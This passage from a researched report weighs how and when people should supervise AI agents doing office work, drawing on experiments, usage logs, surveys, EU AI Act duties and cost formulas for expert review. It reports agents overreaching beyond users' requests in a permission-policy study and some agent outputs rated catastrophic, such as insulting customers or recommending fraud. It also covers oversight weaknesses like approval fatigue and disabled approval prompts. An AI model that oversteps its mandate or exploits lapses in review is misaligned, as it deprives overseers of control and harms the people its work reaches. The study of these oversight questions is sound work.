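of these cases correctly. This threshold rises as the AI improves. If the AI in the bird task were right 95% of the time instead of 73%, the threshold would be 82%. People who still chose correctly in 86% of cases would raise the result only from 95% to 96%, where they had once added 9 points to their own score and 17 to the AI's. They would also be looking for rarer errors, so they might not keep up the 86%.

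### Decisions and longer pieces of work

The 2024 analysis also found that results depended on the type of task. Teams did worse than their stronger member on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and somewhat better than either member on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (+0.19). The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

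Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need insight with routine parts that AI can fill in, so the person and the AI can each do what they do well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

Differences between task types may partly reflect whether people or AI are stronger at each task. In the 2026 update, AI alone clearly beat people on decision tasks, while the two were about level on creation tasks. The older advantage for creation tasks might therefore not hold if AI writes much better than the people it works with.

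Dividing up the work looks more promising. Only three of the older experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the update, dividing the work was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone, whichever was better. But this finding comes from comparing different studies, and researchers who divided up a task may have picked tasks that divide well.

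Neither analysis is a good forecast for an agent in late 2026. Both include only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, and about 85% of the older results concern choices from a fixed set, a very different task from writing a quarterly report. For the update, AI agents also did the searching, read the papers and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and call for larger independent checks. The two analyses agree, which is reassuring because people did this work for the first one.

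### Two fields in which AI did well alone

In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The lawyers could use digital search tools but not AI. Graders scored the answers on three criteria, with accuracy counting for half. The lawyers scored 69%, ChatGPT 74%, Midpage 76%, Alexi 77% and Counsel Stack 78%, according to Kahn's *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* (2025).

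Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the best-known legal research products didn't take part. This makes the test less useful to a law firm choosing a product, but it hardly weakens the finding about lawyers, because ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, also outperformed the lawyers.

The test included no lawyers who worked with AI, which is the arrangement law firms use. A partner at Quinn Emanuel told Kahn that AI now writes drafts there and junior lawyers check them. Nobody knows whether a lawyer's check would have raised or lowered Counsel Stack's 78%, and evidence from other fields suggests either could happen. The test also covered only answering research questions, which is a smaller job than writing the briefs that use the answers.

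Kahn also describes an advertising study by business professors at New York University and Emory University. They compared beauty product advertisements made by human experts, made by experts and then edited by AI, and made entirely by AI. The advertisements made entirely by AI did best, with a 19% rise in click-through rate in an online trial. Those edited by AI did worse than those that experts made without AI.

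The combination clearly did worse than either side alone, but the AI was the editor. When experts work with AI, the expert usually corrects the AI's draft, and Kahn notes that the researchers didn't test that arrangement. People were almost a third less likely to buy when they knew that AI had made the advertisement, so the AI's advantage depends on customers not being told.

Whether the expert or the AI goes first can affect the result. Kahn mentions a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors giving a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion on the doctor's diagnosis, the result was worse than ChatGPT's own.

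This result is compatible with the trial of the 50 analysts, where the agent probably influenced the analysts partly by going first, because the tasks differ. A diagnosis is right or wrong, so if the AI is usually right, a doctor who leans towards its answer becomes more accurate and can still catch some of its errors. An analyst choosing between two defensible methods doesn't become more accurate by following the agent, and a firm that wanted independent judgement loses some of it. So letting the agent go first makes sense when only a good answer matters, but asking the expert first makes more sense when the firm wants the expert's own view.

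### Where an expert can still add something

The experts' 20-point lead in Workspace-Bench doesn't necessarily contradict the averages, because the best agent there met only 61% of the criteria and the experts may well have been stronger than the agents.

The length of the work also helps the expert. Suppose an agent's report meets 12 of 20 criteria. An expert who fixes half of the eight problems and spoils one part that was fine raises the total to 15. Now suppose an agent makes 100 separate yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. An expert who also catches half of the errors but wrongly overrules 7 of the correct decisions lowers the total to 88. The expert is equally good at finding errors in both examples, but the results differ because a weak agent leaves many errors to find and few correct parts to spoil, and because the expert can repair one part of a report without touching the others.

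But a long report also contains choices, some made early enough to affect everything after them. Two examples are what to substitute for the missing record of departures and whether to use yield per hectare or yield relative to cost. An expert can notice a missing section by reading the report, but noticing a questionable choice usually requires looking into the data or asking what else the agent could have done. The measured benefit from experts will therefore tend to be large under rubrics that reward complete content and small in experiments built around hidden choices.

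Knowing the subject should help with both, and Anthropic's usage logs suggest that people with expertise in a field succeed more often when they use its coding agent for work in that field. But in the hiring test, four of the six experts who trained a model missed the leakage. General data science expertise may matter less than the habit of asking how the agent constructed each variable.

As agents improve, experts will outperform them on fewer parts of the work, and catching errors will add less value. Experts' knowledge of things that aren't in the files, such as whether the cooperative is short of land or money, should stay valuable for longer. The 50 analysts had no such knowledge because the cooperative didn't exist. Repeating the coin-flip experiment with analysts who work on their own employer's data would show whether people with such knowledge use it or follow the agent anyway.

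## How organisations supervise agents in practice

Companies that use agents have had to decide when a person should check the work, although experiments have not settled the question. In a 2025 survey, most deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. In usage logs from coding, people gave agents more freedom as they gained experience using them. Neither source compares supervised and unsupervised agents on the same jobs, so both are better evidence of what organisations do than of whether it works.

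### Ten steps or fewer

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. GLM-5.1 needed between 30 and 60 turns per task in Workspace-Bench, so if a step is roughly a turn, most of these agents would stop for a person long before finishing such a task.

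Teams might want short runs because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices its own mistakes, it completes ten steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but fifty steps only 36% of the time.

Most teams also restrict what the agent can decide. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatments, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each step but can't skip or reorder steps. Another agent can only read a company's live systems and write bug reports, which engineers then act on. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated copy of the system with automated checks.

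The respondents were recruited largely through Berkeley events and the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Companies have probably let agents run for longer since then, though the increase may be smaller than the models' progress would suggest. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades can break an agent's workflow.

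### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used logs to study how people supervise agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

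Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be right, but part of the increase is probably because users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. The logs don't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of the mistakes.

Most of these runs are short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

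The same study covers 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A classifier found apparent human involvement in 73% of them, which is an upper bound because it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, so people seem to supervise complex tasks less, even though mistakes are probably more likely in them.

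### Expertise and success in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made around 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. Because the rating is specific to the task, an accountant who has never used Python can still be rated an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles a case.

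Claude also judged whether users achieved their goals. "Verified success" also required stronger evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
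| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the person's broad occupational group. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by assigning a supervisor with a working knowledge of the field instead of its best specialist.

But the ratings for expertise and success aren't independent. Asking Claude to run tests makes a user look more expert, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success. Similarly, a user whom Claude keeps correcting looks like a novice, and the session is probably going badly for the same reason. This overlap could account for part of the gap, and controlling for the type of task doesn't remove it.

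Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and a novice's to about five, which is 140% more. After controls for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale added only 9%. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is

1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41,

or 41% more. So over half of the difference seems to come from what experts work on and which models they use.

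These results may not carry over to office work. Only 13% of the sessions in the June study mainly produced analysis or prose, and software is unusually easy to check, because a user can run the program and see whether it works. A market analysis can't be tested that way. Anthropic notes in its February study that checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. An expert could matter more in such fields, because only someone with the same knowledge can spot the errors.

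The June study also can't show what a person adds to the agent's work, because it leaves out the sessions in the logs that are closest to autonomous execution, in which a user or program sends a single prompt and the agent does the rest. Anthropic also doesn't know whether anyone used the finished work.

### From doing the work to supervising it

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study, describes how large companies introduced generative AI between 2023 and 2025. Its interviews were with AI leaders and others at more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The often-quoted figure of more than fifty companies includes those that only took part in meetings and events. Many of the interviewees were managers, who may see less of the tedious checking than the people who do it.

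Across these companies, workers moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, an AI tool assembles documents for applications to approve new medicines, using material that staff would otherwise have to collect from experts across the company. The company hoped to cut the time for an application from about six months to three or four. The person in charge still has to know what a good answer to a regulator looks like, and Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice couldn't do the job with the tool because they couldn't validate its output.

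Another company limited what the AI does instead of adding a reviewer. A language model sorts customers' inquiries, and an ordinary program sends a fixed reply for each category, because the company couldn't predict what the model would write.

Companies began to discuss agents only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah saw them as an incremental change from older office "bots", which follow a fixed series of clicks and leave exceptions to a person. They based that view on early deployments, which provide little evidence about agents that can work for hours.

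### Reasons beyond average quality

A company may want a person involved even if the agent's work is as good as an expert's on average, because someone has to answer for the result. Armstrong and Shah warn of a moral hazard in which workers hand in impressive AI output that they don't understand, and colleagues are unlikely to trace an error back to them. Making a named person accountable gives that person a reason to check the work. But a manager who has two minutes to sign a 40-page report can't check much of it, so accountability gives the company someone to blame without improving the report.

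People also know things that aren't in the files. They interrupted Claude Code most often to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). For the quarterly report, the finance manager might tell the agent that the company changed how it counts returns. This information is most useful before the agent calculates anything, rather than when the manager reviews the finished report.

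An agent can ask for such information itself. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, people may not answer independently. The 50 analysts in the coin-flip trial mostly chose whatever the agent favoured.

Another reason for supervision is that an average can hide rare but serious errors. According to Anthropic, only 0.8% of agents' actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would need to approve only about eight of every 1,000 actions to cover the irreversible ones. In document work, the irreversible action is often sending the document, so approving it properly means checking the whole document. Some errors also take a long time to surface. Pan and colleagues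 found that builders of AI agents for insurance may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

### What EU law requires

Some companies will have a legal duty to provide human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

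Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every result. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* describes two groups of high-risk systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the Commission proposed to delay. The law firm VdA gives the dates after the 2026 amendment.

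| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and evaluating employees | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, or AI systems that are such products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most office work falls outside both groups. Article 14 won't apply to an agent that writes a quarterly report or a market analysis, but it will normally apply to one that ranks job applicants. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes an exemption for some systems that only do preparatory work before a person takes over. Tools that profile individuals don't qualify, so most software for ranking applicants isn't exempt. Article 14 therefore won't require a manager to approve every budget, although contracts or professional rules may.

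### Approval without attention

One argument against constantly checking agents' work is that it causes delays. If an agent finishes a report in 20 minutes but the manager doesn't look at it for three hours, a faster agent won't help much. With several agents, the review queue grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing work faster than people can review it. Reviewers get tired, start to trust the output and eventually lose the skills they need to judge it. The company may not notice because approvals still arrive on time.

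Interviews and incident reports support at least the claim that reviewers tire. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the work was good.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how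 risky automatic approval is.

AI companies make a similar argument. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that people should see only uncertain or high-impact actions. Anthropic also opposes rules requiring people to approve every action. These companies sell agents, and customers like agents that interrupt less, but the practitioners' accounts support their argument.

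### Reviewing only the exceptions

One alternative is to let the agent handle routine cases and pass unusual ones to a person. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations, based on interviews between August 2025 and February 2026. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed the exceptions, compared with 30% where people approved the AI's work.

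The 41-point difference is a poor estimate of what a company would gain by dropping approvals. Companies probably keep approvals for harder or riskier work, which Pereira and colleagues acknowledge as a possible explanation. The figures measure productivity, and most come from the companies themselves. The sample also contains only successes, so it would exclude a system that was shut down after approving a disastrous invoice.

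Someone or something also has to find the exceptions. The coding company Cursor uses a model to review actions that its standing rules don't cover. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. This greatly reduces the attention people need to give the agent, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the model misses. At Taobao, most of the loss in ratings came from chats in which nobody stepped in, so the alerts missed a lot of dissatisfaction.

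### Checking a sample

Random checks can catch problems that trigger no alert. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model score its confidence in each output. Experts review the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest.

Sampling is better for measuring an error rate than for stopping individual errors. If an agent gets a share *p* of its reports wrong and an expert checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one bad report is

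1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

assuming that the expert recognises every error. With an error rate of 1%, checking 50 reports gives a 39% chance of finding a bad one, and checking 300 gives 95%. But if the 300 come from a total of 6,000, about 57 of the 60 bad reports still reach their readers. A company can accept this for internal summaries but probably not for payments.

Companies can test the reviewers in the same way. MIT's executive summary of *Humans in the Loop* (2026) suggests planting errors and rewarding workers who find them, and the full report compares random checks to extra airport screening. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds audits of past decisions, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a ban on reviewers who benefit from approving the output. These ideas are plausible, but neither publication offers a trial showing that they improve review of agents'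 office work.

### Setting rules in advance

A company can also decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one by one, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

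The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. The rates themselves can be estimated from the published counts. The group set 140 rules, four per person, so it had 35 people. Each person faced seven cases of overreach, 245 in total, and 148 of these went through, so the group blocked about 40%. People who approved each action therefore blocked about 60%, and the model about 54%.

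The rules failed mostly because they left participants to decide case by case. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 actions went through because the participant approved them when asked. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but didn't reliably save time once setup time was counted.

Approving every action worked best here, but 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't test the argument about fatigue. Someone who gets hundreds of prompts in a session may do much worse. The tasks were also simulated personal errands, and a professional with real accounts to protect might choose "never" more often.

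Many of the companies in the 2025 interviews avoid this problem by building the rule into the software. An agent with read-only access can't delete a file, even when its supervisor is tired. It can still put the wrong total in a report, so this kind of rule limits damage to a company's systems but does little to improve the agent's documents.

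## Calculating when an expert's time is worth its cost

A company pays for the time an expert spends checking an agent's work whether or not the expert finds a problem. Researchers at Upwork and OpenAI have published short formulas for weighing that cost against the benefit. The results depend heavily on two numbers that are mostly guesses: how much damage an unnoticed failure does, and what share of failures the expert notices.

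### The value at which feedback pays for itself

Yi and colleagues compare ways of working by their expected net value. If a method succeeds with probability *s* and costs *c*, and a successful job is worth *V*, then

expected net value = s × V − c.

A second method that costs more and succeeds more often is worth using when the extra successes are worth more than the extra cost. The two methods break even at

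V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of Upwork's jobs alone and 51.2% after feedback. A review took 20 minutes on average, according to VentureBeat. At an assumed wage of $45 an hour, that is $15 per job, and the agent's running cost is small enough to ignore. So

V* = 15 / (0.512 − 0.398) ≈ $132.

Feedback would therefore justify its cost on jobs worth more than $132. Upwork reports that most of the benchmark's jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, so the break-even value falls inside that range. But a budget is only a lower bound on *V*, because a client who pays $50 for a job presumably expects more than $50 of value from it.

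The $15 covers one review per job, but in Upwork's procedure a freelancer also grades the second attempt. For Claude, that means 481 reviews (322 + 159) to rescue 37 jobs, which raises the break-even value to about $195. With the 14.5 minutes per review that People Managing People gives, the break-even value would be about $95 with one review per job and $141 if second attempts are also graded.

Yi and colleagues also draw a diagram that divides jobs into three zones by value. The agent does the least valuable jobs alone, gets feedback on those in the middle, and leaves the most valuable to a person. The researchers call their economic model illustrative and publish no table of the costs behind it.

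The middle zone, where feedback is the best choice, doesn't always exist. Suppose a freelancer would complete 95% of these jobs and charge $50 for each. The agent alone is then the best choice for jobs worth up to about $91, and the freelancer alone is best for jobs worth more. With these success rates, feedback is the best choice for some jobs only if the freelancer charges more than about $73.

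### Failures that nobody notices

Under the break-even rule, a failed job is worth nothing, but a bad report can cause a large loss if somebody uses it. Let *L* be the cost of using a failed job without noticing that it failed.

Without a review, the company uses everything the agent delivers. It gains *V* on 39.8% of jobs and loses *L* on the other 60.2%. With a reviewer who catches every failure, it gains *V* on 51.2% of jobs and throws the rest away. The gain from the review is

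(0.512V − 15) − (0.398V − 0.602L) = 0.114V + 0.602L − 15.

For a $50 job, the review loses about $9 if an unnoticed failure costs nothing and gains about $21 if it costs $50. The review breaks even when *L*, the cost of an unnoticed failure, is about $15.

In the second case, $30.10 of the benefit comes from the reviewer rejecting bad work before anyone uses it, and only $5.70 comes from jobs that the reviewer's feedback rescues. Upwork's publicity was about the rescued jobs.

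No reviewer catches everything. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of the failures, and can always tell whether the second attempt fixed the problem, the gain becomes

d × (0.114V + 0.602L) − 15.

With *V* and *L* both at $50, a reviewer who misses half of the failures adds about $3 per job instead of $21. If the reviewer also misses half of the second attempts that fail, the review loses about $3. Even without those additional misses, the review pays for itself only if the reviewer catches at least 42% of the failures.

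Some professionals catch fewer than half of the errors in work they review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At a 30% catch rate, the review in the example would lose about $4 per job. Patient messages are very different from spreadsheets, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a miss rate of one half isn't too pessimistic.

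*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can't find some errors by reading the output. The reviewer can look up a citation to see whether it exists, but nothing on the page points to a precedent that the agent missed, so finding it would require redoing the research. That seems too strong, since a specialist may know which precedent ought to be there, and the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Still, the agent saves nothing when a check requires redoing the work, because the check then costs about as much as doing the job by hand.

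### Trying the agent first

Upwork's rule allows a job to stay unfinished. In most offices someone has to finish it, so a failure by the agent means that a person does the job after all. Let the agent take *M* minutes, the review *R* minutes and the job by hand *H* minutes, and let the agent succeed with probability *w*. Trying the agent first takes

M + R + (1 − w) × H

minutes on average. This is less than *H* when

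w > (M + R) / H.

Patwardhan and colleagues made this calculation for GDPval, the benchmark that compares models' work with professionals'. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so it had to succeed at least

(4.5 + 109) / 404 ≈ 28%

of the time. Its success rate was 39%, which brings the average down to 360 minutes, a saving of 44. The table gives speed and cost relative to a professional working alone, so a figure below 1 means that using the model made things worse.

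| Model | Success rate | Speed, one try | Cost saving, one try | Speed, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.90× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.18× | 1.39× |

If no one reviewed or repaired its work, GPT-5 would be 90 times as fast as the professional and would cost 1/474 as much. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that OpenAI's announcement put both the speed and cost advantages at roughly 100 times. Nearly all of that advantage disappears once a person has to read every file and redo the bad ones.

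The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the model, because the expert would improve the request each time, but Upwork's results don't support that view. Claude passed 40% of jobs on the first attempt but only 23% of the retries, even with comments, and the other two agents did no better on retries than on first attempts. Jobs that an agent has already failed are harder than average, so 1.39 is probably too high.

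Other assumptions make the estimates too low. Under the formula, the expert redoes every failed task from scratch, and a deliverable counts as a failure if it compares badly with a professional's, even when a client could use it. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's failures, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and judged 23% to be better than the professional's version. The remaining half or so were usable but weaker. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic deliverables, they would redo 0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 18% of tasks, and the speed-up would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

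Lijo puts the speed-up for one try between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on whether repairing a failure takes as long as a complete redo or no time at all. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing work that takes 404 minutes by hand, even a perfect, instantaneous agent can't make the process more than 404 / 109 ≈ 3.7 times as fast.

The estimates also leave out the cost of rare catastrophic failures, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or about 1.8% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, for example because the agent insulted a customer or recommended fraud. At $86 per review, preventing these failures would alone justify reviewing every deliverable if each one cost more than about $4,700 and the reviewer caught them all.

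### Measured and assumed inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's success rate, alone and after feedback | 39.8%, 51.2% | Measured on 322 small jobs, without a control group for the retry |
| Length of an Upwork review | 20 minutes | Average that Upwork gave to the press |
| Reviewer's pay | $45 an hour | Assumed |
| Value of a job | $50 | Assumed |
| Cost of an unnoticed failure | $0 or $50 | Assumed |
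| Share of failures that the reviewer catches | 100% or 50% | Assumed |
| GDPval task by hand | 404 minutes | Experts' own estimates, which other experts checked |
| GDPval review | 109 minutes | Measured while experts graded for the benchmark |
| GPT-5's success rate on GDPval | 39% | Measured against a professional's work |
| Repairing a failed GDPval task | 404 minutes | Assumed |

The $45 hourly rate is close to the pay in GDPval, which works out to about $47 an hour ($86 for 109 minutes). GDPval used median wages, though its experts were more experienced than the median worker.

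The 109 minutes may differ from the time a normal review takes. Graders compared two or more deliverables and had to justify their ranking, which takes longer than reading one file. But they didn't have to find every wrong number, which someone approving a budget should do.

### Fewer failures that are harder to find

Trying the agent first saves more time when the agent is better. GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons. At that rate, if the agent's work and the review took the same time as before, the speed-up for one try would rise from 1.12 to about 1.75.

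Reviewing each job becomes harder to justify when most reviews find no failures. The table shows how much an unnoticed failure must cost for a $15 review of a $50 job to be worth paying for, assuming feedback fixes the same share of failures as it did for Claude.

| Agent's success rate alone | Reviewer catches every failure | Reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 39.8% | $15 | $40 |
| 70% | $41 | $91 |
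| 90% | $141 | $291 |
| 99% | $1,491 | $2,991 |

The remaining errors may also take longer to find. Lijo has a model for this, in which the chance of finding an error within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. Let *q* be the agent's error rate, *r* the minutes needed to repair an error on the spot, and *c* the minutes it costs later if it gets through. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average:

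q × e^(−t/k) × (c − r) / k > 1.

The best time to stop is therefore

t = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (c − r).

If *q* is below *q₀*, checking isn't worth it. If *q* is above *q₀*, the errors that get through amount to *q₀*, however good the agent is. With a better agent, the reviewer then spends less time checking, so the final work doesn't improve.

Lijo's example sets *k* at 5 minutes, *r* at 10 and *c* at 600, so *q₀* is 0.85%. The next table compares the agent in this example with a better one whose errors take four times as long to find. All the inputs are invented.

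| | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 10% |
| Average time to find an error | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Best checking time | 18 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Errors that get through | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Checking, repairs and later damage | 26 minutes | 43 minutes |

The better agent makes a third as many errors but costs the company more. Whether real agents develop this way is unknown, because it depends on how *k* changes between generations, which benchmarks don't measure.

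A company also needs evidence before it stops checking deliverables. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to check 352 of them and find no errors. At $15 per check, that costs $5,280, and the company may have to start again for a new model or a different kind of task.

Checking only the doubtful cases may be cheaper. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the rest. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of $50 jobs and each unnoticed failure costs $50. Reviewing every job loses about $9 per job. But if a fifth of the jobs contain four fifths of the failures, and the company can identify that fifth, reviewing only those jobs gains about $2 per job. Identifying them is hard, and the models that predicted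 which outputs professionals would reject did so poorly.

AI assistance can also make reviews cheaper. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check court files against legal requirements. Review time fell by more than 25% and accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. If GDPval's reviews took a quarter less time, the success rate GPT-5 needs would fall from 28% to 21%. However, checking a court file against a fixed list of requirements is easier to assist than reviewing an open-ended market analysis.

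### One check for several steps

The formulas so far treat a job as a single piece of work. In the economics paper *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) divide it into steps and ask where a person should check. If each attempt by the agent takes a person *a* minutes of prompting and checking and succeeds with probability *q*, repeating the step until it succeeds takes *a*/*q* minutes of the person's time on average. The agent should do the step if this is less than the time the person would take to do it by hand, which is the same condition as in the try-first rule.

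The result changes when the agent does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. In one of their examples, with times read as minutes:

| Step | By hand | One attempt and check | Agent's success rate | Expected time with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Taken one at a time, the first two steps should go to the person and the third to the agent, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the agent does all three and the person checks only the end result, the expected time is

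4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 15.6 minutes.

The agent needs almost four attempts on average and is bad at the second step, but the person no longer spends 25 minutes on the first step. An expert may therefore make better use of their time by checking the work once at the end than by working on the steps where the agent is weakest.

This depends on the final check being quick and reliable. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the third step takes 4 minutes no matter how many steps came before it, and that the check reveals any earlier failure. But someone reviewing a quarterly report would also have to go back to the source files. If the final check took more than about 9 minutes, the chain would cost more than dividing the work step by step. Their assumption suits work in which an early mistake visibly ruins the result, such as a program that won't run.

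### Who pays for a missed error

All of these calculations assume that one party bears both the cost of the check and the damage from an error. In an office, the employee spends the time checking, while the company or its client bears most of the damage. An employee who skips a 20-minute check saves 20 minutes, even if the company loses $500 on average as a result.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who weighs these costs rationally. In the model, a more capable AI can lower the quality of the work, because employees who are poor at checking start to delegate jobs they would have done better themselves. This can happen even if employees are not lazy and do not misplace their trust in the AI. Rewarding employees for visible checking makes more of them check, though the effect depends on how good they are at it.

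In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole companies. They expect the cost of having AI do the work to fall much faster than the cost of checking it, so companies will profit from releasing unchecked work while others bear part of the risk. Their forecast comes from a theoretical model, and the court-file experiment shows that AI can also reduce the cost of checking.

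Huang and colleagues also apply their model to real data on a clinician who read medical images with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' diagnosis in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI matched it in 14. With the AI, the clinician matched it in 15 and took about a third less time per case. In the model, these results mean that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, although that estimate rests on a difference of one case, 15 versus 14.
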